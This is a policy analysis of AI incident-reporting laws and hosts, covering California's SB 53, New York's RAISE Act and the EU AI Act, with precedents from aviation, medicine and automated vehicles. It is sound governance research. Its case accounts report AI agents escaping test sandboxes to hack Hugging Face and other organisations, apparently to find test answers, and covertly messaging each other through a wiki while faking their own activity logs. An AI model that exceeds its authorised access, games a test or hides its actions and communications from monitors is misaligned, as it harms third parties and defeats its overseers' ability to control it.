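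The Coast Guard's National Response Center is one model for simplifying the first notice of an incident. A company that spills oil, or more than a set amount of a hazardous chemical, must call it immediately, at any hour. The centre forwards each report, so the caller doesn't have to work out which agency should respond, and the centre doesn't need experts on every chemical.

An AI desk could work in much the same way. It would have sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications to the State Department. It could send a report of a stolen model to the FBI and the NSA, and a report of a discriminatory hiring tool to a civil rights agency. CISA could run such a desk without becoming an expert in discrimination, which answers much of Croxton and colleagues' objection. A neutral host could later receive a de-identified copy of each report and look for patterns.

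A single desk would not reduce the paperwork much unless the other agencies accepted its form in place of their own. It would also be a bad place for confidential reports, because its job is to tell other agencies, including regulators, what happened and who was involved. The National Response Center reliably hears about serious spills partly because the law requires companies to report them, but no federal law yet requires an AI developer to report that its agent has escaped.

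## The case for and against a legal duty to report

California and the European Union already require some AI companies to report some incidents, and New York and Illinois will join them in January 2027. Pressure for a national duty in the United States grew in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" (Fortune, 2026). The breach also showed how little existing laws cover, since California officials concluded that it fell below the state's reporting threshold.

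### Why supporters want compulsion

When a company reports a failure, it alone faces the lawsuits, worried customers and attention from regulators, while every other developer can learn from the report for free. In an invented example, a report costs the company that files it $5 million and saves each of ten developers, including that company, $1 million. The ten together gain $5 million, but the company that filed loses $4 million, so it has good reason to keep quiet. If all ten have one such failure and the law makes all of them report, each pays $5 million and saves $10 million. A company might therefore refuse to report voluntarily and still welcome a law that makes everyone do it.

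This reasoning holds only if the lessons reach the other nine companies. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if reports stay with a state agency that has little authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets few of the benefits.

Supporters also argue that companies have the most reason to hide the worst events, because these bring the largest lawsuits and the worst publicity. The host of a voluntary system would then receive many reports of minor slips and few of serious failures. This would distort risk estimates, such as those for insurance policies, which Wei and Heim list among the uses of incident data. A severe event is harder to hide if it has a victim. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the intrusion by itself, but it did not know whose agents were responsible until OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

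The third argument is that a duty on every company removes the competitive disadvantage of being the only one to admit a failure, although it doesn't remove the lawsuits. Arnold and Llerena point out that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but after the breach they called for the state to strengthen its successor, SB 53, according to Mission Local. A company that has already been criticized for disclosing a failure has an interest in making its rivals disclose theirs.

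A reporting law could put careful companies at a disadvantage even if it applied the same rules to everyone. Most reporting duties start when a company discovers an incident, so a developer that searches its logs carefully will have more to report than one that barely looks. Unless the law also required monitoring, companies that search diligently, as Anthropic did with its repeated scans, could appear to have worse records.

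Some supporters argue from public safety more than from economics. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a compulsory incident regime because it considers frontier AI (the most capable models) "security-critical", like civilian nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. California's legislature gave a more modest reason when it passed SB 53. It found that major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

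### What opponents fear

A company that could be fined for not reporting an incident needs to know which incidents it must report, and legislators have found that hard to specify. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) sees the same difficulty in the phrase "critical safety incident" as in CIRCIA, a cyber incident reporting law. Four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, regulators had not settled what counts as reportable. Even small differences in wording can cause trouble. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that the Act defines a serious incident as an "incident", while the OECD's definition uses "event", which in EU digital law often means something that might lead to an incident.

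Vague rules can also produce too many reports. If the penalty for missing a reportable event far outweighs the effort of filing a report, a cautious lawyer will report everything and say as little as possible each time, and government staff will have to read it all. The experts whose advice led to SB 53 expected difficulties that included defining adverse events and paying for staff to monitor the reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside AI companies, where automated monitors raise so many alerts that checking them is a burden.

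So far, though, the state laws seem to have produced too few reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that, by the end of November, no known case of an agent breaking out had clearly met the definition that all three states use. The fear of too many reports is a better argument against broadening these laws than against the laws as they stand.

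The burden on small firms is also light, because the state laws mostly exempt them. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A California Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch". But these limits can also exclude dangerous systems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A threshold based on computing power would miss a model like that, as well as many of the agents that other companies build on top of existing models. Matias and Zhang would rather base the rules on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works, which would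 cover many more companies.

Opponents also worry that an early law will require reports of the wrong events and then be hard to correct. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) accept that a premature response could entrench ineffective policies, but add that delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. They argue that a reporting law produces the evidence that later laws need. This is persuasive for a law that is easy to change, but SB 53 is only partly so. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

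One argument against a new AI reporting law is that it would mostly add paperwork, because existing law already covers some incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviews the US rules. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers about safety.

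None of these laws would necessarily apply to a company that discovered alarming behaviour in a test, if no data leaked and neither investors nor consumers lost anything. Liability law also has gaps. People cannot sue over a failure they never hear about, and Fischer and Presta note that the main federal statute on computer hacking requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own.

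The EU has tried to avoid duplicate reporting. In industries that already have their own reporting channels, such as medical devices and financial technology, the AI Act requires companies to report only violations of fundamental rights by high-risk systems, according to RSM, an accounting and consulting firm. RSM still considers the obligations demanding, because companies have to spot, investigate and escalate problems very quickly.

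In the United States, complaints about duplication mainly concern state laws. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, argue that costly rules from a few large Democratic states will "derail" American AI development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears a chilling effect. It also describes the state laws as converging. On incident reporting, California, New York and Illinois differ more in their deadlines than in what they cover.

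SB 53 could also reduce the patchwork of reporting rules by letting developers follow a federal standard instead of California's. The state's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated standard, and it breaks California law if it fails to do so. In principle, this could make voluntary federal guidance, such as October's *Key Practices*, binding on a company that chose it.

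### What the laws require

The main duties differ in whom they cover, who receives the reports and how quickly a company must file.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Events | First deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
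| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national market surveillance authorities | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Set by member states |
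| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures (in force since November 2025) | Network operators, mainly to provincial internet regulators | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Under existing cybersecurity laws |

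SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which can be condensed as follows:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage.
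3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth part can apply before anyone is hurt. Stealing a model's weights would not trigger the duty if nobody died or was injured as a result.

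The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in some ways. It covers malfunctions that lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Discrimination can therefore count, unlike in California. But the definition also leaves out near misses.

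How strict these deadlines are depends largely on when they start to run. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the company determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so a company could delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. Under Article 73, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), the time runs once the provider is aware of a possible incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it.

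A first report can be short. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model, and New York will require the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This keeps the burden low but gives investigators little information about causes. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report, but the provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

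Article 55 sets no fixed reporting deadline for general-purpose models, but the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code's deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A provider that doesn't yet know something must say so in its report.

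The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large under SB 53, and a smaller share for any bigger company. The fine alone would give a company little reason to report an incident if it feared that doing so would lead to a far more expensive lawsuit. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is a stronger deterrent.

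California protects the reports from public records requests, but its emergency office and attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. EU authorities must also protect confidential information. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows those authorities to share it with countries outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement, which might be how some American agencies first learn about an American company's failure.

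### The hosts that lawmakers chose

California has incident reports sent to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The legislature wanted public authorities to learn about dangers promptly and respond, which is similar to the argument for having a security agency receive reports. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers and the public can file confidentially through a portal at the state's cybersecurity centre. The office must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review reports from the public. From January 2027, it will publish an annual summary that leaves out names.

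New York chose a regulator, a new office in the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, and gave it the power to write rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes the office's job as evaluating large developers and promoting transparency, while the attorney general can sue large developers that fail to report. But Davis Polk explains that all frontier developers have to report critical safety incidents. A smaller developer that trains a large enough model will therefore have to report but will face less risk of a penalty if it doesn't.

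The power to write rules is useful because the definitions will probably need refining. California's emergency office has very little of this power. Its officials could say that an event fell below the reporting threshold, but only the legislature could change the threshold.

Article 73 sends reports to the national authorities that police product safety, which suits a law that treats high-risk AI as a regulated product. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes the trigger as an incident that arises from using such a system. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning, accountability and public trust among the duty's aims, so the EU has given one channel both of the aims that Wei and Heim found hard to combine. Reports about the most powerful general-purpose models go to the European Commission's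 AI Office instead. Few companies make such models, and they sell them across the EU, so a single specialist body makes more sense than 27 national ones.

China's duty to report comes from cybersecurity law, and reports go through the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The deadlines are much shorter than those in the West, but the duty falls on an operator whose own network or data is harmed. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems, the attacked company would be the obvious one to report, as under CIRCIA. China's 2023 rules on generative AI separately require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and tell the authorities. Neither duty is designed to collect evidence about why agents exceed their instructions.

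Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries assessed in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information up to the end of August.

The UK leaves AI to its existing regulators. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Shaffer Shane argues that they are not enough. Some regulators would collect some incident reports, but these would probably miss the new kinds of harm that frontier models might cause. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, and Shaffer Shane argues that the government should not have to rely on the news to learn of them.

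The proposed host is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It would begin with the government's own use of AI in public services, where a failure might wrongly cut off someone's benefits. It would then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are, and build a team to monitor and investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. Public bodies have no competitors to fear, so the government could test its forms and categories on itself before imposing them on companies. But it would learn little about frontier developers at first, and because DSIT promotes the use of AI, it might be reluctant to publicise failures.

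### The Hugging Face breach under each law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with the usual safeguards turned off. Agents built on the models escaped the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited. At the time it was unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

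Hugging Face, the victim, said it contacted law enforcement when it noticed suspicious activity. It was less clear whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. The National (2026) asked OpenAI, the White House's cyber office and the FBI. The FBI declined to comment, and the other two had not replied by publication. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

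In California, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Of the definition's four parts, only the one about deception could have applied, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Arnold and Llerena went through this part element by element in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the exemption for evaluations probably did not help OpenAI, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. KQED read the exemption as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording favours the narrower reading. Arnold and Llerena considered the last element the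 hardest to satisfy, because the breach was a long way from an event that could kill more than 50 people.

In late August, after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. This makes the case for a duty to report stronger than it appeared in July, although the question of catastrophic risk remains open.

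The threshold is flawed because the company had to know whether its agents had been deceptive, and how dangerous that was, before it could tell whether it had to report. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting system is supposed to produce that information, and should not require it in advance.

New York and Illinois would have reached the same result because they use essentially the same definition. Their 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet that definition, so it would have made no difference. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

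Article 73 of the EU's law also fit poorly, since it concerns high-risk systems in use, and these were general-purpose models under test. Article 55 was the relevant provision, but lawyers disagree about whether it required OpenAI to report the breach. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably fell outside the Act's definition of a serious incident because it caused no death, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report this breach, but that the law may not cover future ones.

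OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. Outsiders can't be sure the law prompted the notification, since OpenAI also told the public. But a company unsure of its legal position risked a far larger fine by staying silent in Europe than in California. Although the European definition was no clearer than California's, the regulator received a report and had grounds to ask for more.

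### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, used the breach to argue for broader and more demanding duties. Its author, Zaheed Kara, wants reporting laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. He also wants independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, rules on which data to preserve, and required plans to fix failures. He proposes trial safe harbours to encourage more candid early reports.

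The evidence is strongest for covering internal use. Companies usually have their most capable models before the public does, and they sometimes run them internally with fewer safeguards. A duty that began at release would not cover the period in which the Hugging Face breach occurred. The extra burden would fall mostly on large developers, which must already send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

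The more serious objection is that companies might test less. If developers must report every failure in testing, they can reduce their reports by setting easier tests. Arnold and Llerena recognise a similar danger in laws that tie reporting to risk assessments without saying how thorough the assessments must be. They would set minimum requirements and let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. Without such measures, a duty to report failures in internal tests could discourage the testing that reveals problems early.

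Requiring reports of near misses raises the same concerns about vague definitions and too many reports, especially if agents escaped as often that summer as some researchers suspect. Arnold and Llerena would make companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or signs of advanced hacking ability. This would capture more useful events than SB 53 does, but it is even vaguer, because a company would have to guess what officials already know. They rely on regulators to write detailed rules.

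A factual trigger would be easier to apply, because a company can usually establish whether its agent entered someone else's system without permission, even if it cannot yet say whether the agent was being deceptive. The law could require a short notice of such events and a fuller account later. For escapes that never left the company's own network, it could require only periodic totals. This would address much of the objection about volume, but it would miss dangerous behaviour that involved no intrusion.

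The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows why GovAI wants independent inquiries to be compulsory. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how badly its security had failed or how it had responded. They still uncovered important facts about the agents but could say little about the company.

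A compulsory inquiry would be expensive, and "sufficiently serious" is another phrase someone would have to define. This vagueness would do less harm than in a reporting threshold, because an official could decide after reading the first report, so the company would not have to guess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency for this purpose, as part of a system that would also accept voluntary reports and reports from the public.

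Uncertainty about definitions matters least for rules on preserving data. Investigators need good records whichever law turns out to apply, and a developer cannot recreate a log it has deleted. Since OpenAI's agents falsified some of their logs, the rules would have to require records that agents could not alter. Storage costs money, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging what users do raises privacy concerns. Privacy is less of a problem for internal tests, which seldom involve the public's conversations.

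Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which knew for days that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. It would also make it riskier for a developer to conceal an incident, because the victim could name the developer. Tracing is harder for models that anyone can download and modify. New York's law partly allows for this by letting a developer describe the limits of what it knows when it reports an incident involving a version that someone else has modified.

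The requirement to fix failures comes closest to ordinary regulation. GovAI proposes requiring developers to plan their remedies, having someone check that they carry them out, and sharing the lessons with the rest of the industry. Sharing lessons would provide the common benefit on which the economic case for a duty depends. The EU's rules don't guarantee this benefit because they don't require developers to share lessons routinely. Opponents could fairly object that officials who don't yet understand a failure may approve the wrong remedy. Letting the developer propose a remedy and testing whether it works reduces that risk, but whoever judges the remedy would still need a regulator's power to reject a bad one.

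## Whether companies report without a duty

Supporters of a voluntary hub expect companies to report serious failures as long as the host protects them, while those who favor a legal duty think companies would keep their worst failures to themselves. Part of this disagreement can be checked against how people and companies have behaved in industries that have collected reports for decades, and in AI since 2025.

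### A simple model of the choice

A company that knows about an incident can weigh what it would gain by reporting against what it would lose. As an illustration, suppose it reports when

B + p × F > C

B is the private benefit of reporting, such as useful advice from the host. C is the expected cost of the report in lawsuits and lost reputation. p is the chance that someone finds out about an incident the company didn't report, and F is the penalty the company then pays.

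Suppose B is $500,000 and C is $5 million for a hypothetical incident. Without a law or any other penalty for silence, F is zero and the company does not report. If the company faces California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation and a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $50,000. That raises B + F to $550,000, and the company still does not report. With the same B, the law would change the company's decision only for incidents that cost between $500,000 and $550,000 to report.

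The fine that would make this company report depends heavily on its chance of being caught.

| Chance of discovery | Fine needed to outweigh the cost of reporting |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | More than $90 million |
| 50 per cent | More than $9 million |
| 100 per cent | More than $4.5 million |

A duty to report means companies can be fined for not reporting an incident, but it does not by itself make unreported incidents more likely to be discovered. Improving the chance of discovery requires inspectors, protected whistleblowers or logs that outsiders can check.

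A company can also lose money by staying silent where no law requires it to report. If customers would withdraw $10 million of business over a cover-up, and the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, the expected loss from silence is $5 million. With the $500,000 benefit added, reporting becomes the better choice, and the company reports voluntarily. The model therefore predicts that companies will volunteer incidents that outsiders are likely to notice or that do not make the company look bad, but will keep quiet about embarrassing incidents that only they can see.

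Real companies are less calculating than the model assumes. Many obey a clear law even when breaking it would be cheaper, partly because few lawyers or directors want to approve a violation. The model also assumes that the company has noticed the incident and realises it should report it, which is often untrue in hospitals.

### Evidence from medicine, aviation and data breaches

In many countries, doctors can choose whether to tell the authorities that a drug may have harmed a patient, and they usually don't. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the number of reports with estimates of how many reactions had occurred, based on methods such as closer monitoring of patients. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent. It was still 85 per cent in studies of specific serious reactions to particular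 drugs.

Hospital staff also report little of the harm that happens on their own wards. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of the records of older and disabled patients covered by federal insurance. It found that staff had reported only about 14 per cent of harmful events to their hospitals' internal systems, mostly because they did not consider the rest reportable.

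Doctors and nurses are busy and gain little from filling in a form, so these figures are only a rough guide to how a company with a legal department would behave. They are evidence against relying on goodwill, but they don't show that a duty to report would solve the problem, because a fine cannot make people report events they don't recognise as incidents.

Voluntary reporting can work very well. Telling the FAA that an aircraft has hit a bird or other animal is mostly voluntary, yet Dolbeer estimates that the agency receives reports of about 91 per cent of strikes involving commercial aircraft. A pilot who hits a bird has usually done nothing wrong, and a mechanic may later find a dent or feathers. According to Wei and Heim, air traffic staff submitted 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent that came from other sources. In the model's terms, C is close to zero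 and p is high. Freight railroads had more to give up by joining C3RS, the voluntary railway scheme, and most stayed out.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies much more on mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite an analysis by Rajan, Kramer and Kesselheim (2015), which estimated that device manufacturers with a legal duty to report supplied 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central database. Without the duty, the regulator might receive far fewer reports, though some manufacturers might have reported anyway. The estimate covers only the reports that the FDA received, so it doesn't measure how many device failures manufacturers left out.

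Kesari (2023), which Wei and Heim also cite, comes closer to testing the effect of a law. It found that state rules requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the state's attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average. Wei and Heim suggest that the prospect of reporting may have deterred companies from unsafe practices.

Some of these states exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had stolen the encryption key, which made the encryption useless. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. The companies that stayed silent knew about the theft and could see the risk to customers, but the law did not require them to report it. This is the clearest evidence here that companies will keep serious incidents to themselves when they can.

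Complaints are an indirect measure because many victims never complain. A state that tightens one rule may be improving data protection in other ways at the same time. The effects are also modest. A law that cuts complaints by a tenth is worth having but leaves most of the problem in place.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Automated vehicles are the most direct precedent because they are AI systems already subject to a reporting duty. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and to disclose its vehicles' mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news coverage.

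Over a shared period ending in February 2025, companies reported as many as 22 collisions in a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents and recorded none in just over half of the months. The two monthly counts were also only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to no more than 0.199. Anyone who relied on the news would have missed most of the collisions and misjudged when they were becoming more common.

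Some of this gap is harmless, because journalists have little reason to cover a scraped bumper. The study compared compulsory reports with news stories, so it cannot show how many collisions the companies would have reported voluntarily. The news stories were still useful for large events. Abraham and colleagues could identify, by reading them closely, when the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise stopped.

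The mileage figures may be as valuable as the collision reports. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the vehicles drove much further, so the rate per million miles appeared to fall, although the decline may have been due to chance. No AI reporting law gives officials an equivalent figure for agents, such as the number of tasks they performed or the hours they ran. If reports of escaped agents doubled in a year, officials would struggle to tell whether agents had become more dangerous or companies were using more of them.

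The federal government introduced its own reporting duty in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them. The first figures for driver assistance covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes, 273 of them involving Teslas.

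NHTSA warned against using those totals to rank carmakers. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers may learn about a crash only when a customer complains. The totals also weren't adjusted for how many vehicles each company had on the road or how far they drove. Tesla may well have had more crashes, but it was also more likely to learn of them. AI developers that search their logs carefully can likewise look worse than others because they find more incidents.

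Companies can also file misleading reports when they have a duty to report. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. It later agreed to pay the agency a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash, and the suspension hurt the company far more than either payment. Few AI regulators have a comparable power to stop a company from operating.

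California's system works partly because a few identifiable companies run the vehicles under permits. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfakes, which anonymous users create with software that anyone can copy. Leading AI developers are also few and identifiable, but requiring them to report would reveal little about what other people do with models they have downloaded.

### How the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 came to light

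AI companies have disclosed some serious incidents that no law clearly required them to report. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The timing suggests that companies find it easier to disclose incidents after a competitor has done so, although the news may also have prompted them to search their own logs.

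Other incidents became public without the developer's help. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had been using the site as a message board. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history and published their findings on September 4, 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks.

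A week later, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes this response and is the source for what the company did and did not report to the EU.

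Fischer and Presta describe two slow disclosures. OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month before emailing a general government inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

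The table lists nine of the best-documented cases. "None clear" means that no AI law clearly required the developer to report.

| Event | Who detected or revealed it | Who was told, and when | Duty on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers use Claude against about 30 organisations, September 2025 | Anthropic | Authorities during its investigation; the public about two months after detection | None clear |
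| Anthropic's fourth known intrusion, early 2026 | Anthropic, seven months later | The public, about eight months after the event | None clear |
| RubyGems, May 2026 | Independent researchers | The public, after about four months; no formal report to the EU | Unclear in the EU |
| German wiki, May 2026 | OpenAI knew; outside researchers revealed it | The public, after about four months; no report to the EU | Unclear in the EU |
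| Visa applications, May and August 2026 | Anthropic, in late September | The State Department, about five months after the first | None clear |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | The public, from Hugging Face on July 16 and OpenAI on July 21; also the EU | Not in California; disputed in the EU |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic, after 72 days | The police, after 81 days | None clear |
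| Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI | The Australian government, a month after discovery | None clear |
| Gemini's three intrusions, 2026 | Not publicly established | The public, after nearly two months | None clear |

Outsiders exposed four of the nine incidents or pressed the developer into disclosing them. GovAI also lists government evaluators among those who have made recent incidents public. An outsider was likely to notice the Hugging Face breach because it hit a technology company with its own security team. The wiki was almost abandoned, so OpenAI had less reason to expect discovery, and it did not disclose the incident. The Claude hacking campaign also fits the model, since the attackers were outsiders and catching them made Anthropic look vigilant.

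Anthropic's disclosures about the police and the visa forms fit less well. Nobody had acted on the tip or the applications, so the company could probably have kept quiet for some time. It may have valued a reputation for openness more than it feared criticism. It may also have expected the incidents to become public eventually, because the police and the department had copies of what its models had submitted. Either way, it voluntarily disclosed embarrassing failures that nobody else had noticed, which would be surprising if the strongest arguments for mandatory reporting were right.

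Even the voluntary disclosures were often slow. Most of the delay in the police tip came before Anthropic knew what had happened. In the Australian case, OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach but chose to finish its investigation before disclosing it. Waiting a month would have broken the five-day deadline in the EU's code of practice if the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. The code also expects updates every four weeks, according to act legal, so a company can report early and make corrections later.

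### What the European duty has changed so far

OpenAI sent the EU's AI Office a formal report about the Hugging Face breach but not about the wiki or RubyGems incidents. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. The law is vague enough to allow that reading. The Next Web notes that the code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

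The duty was also new. It has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine these providers until August 2, 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The maximum fine may still have influenced OpenAI, since the company could expect to deal with the same officials for years. But the episode is poor evidence of how companies behave under a fully enforced law.

In early September, the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. If these cases establish that an escape during testing is reportable, companies will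 find it harder to use the vague definition to justify not reporting.

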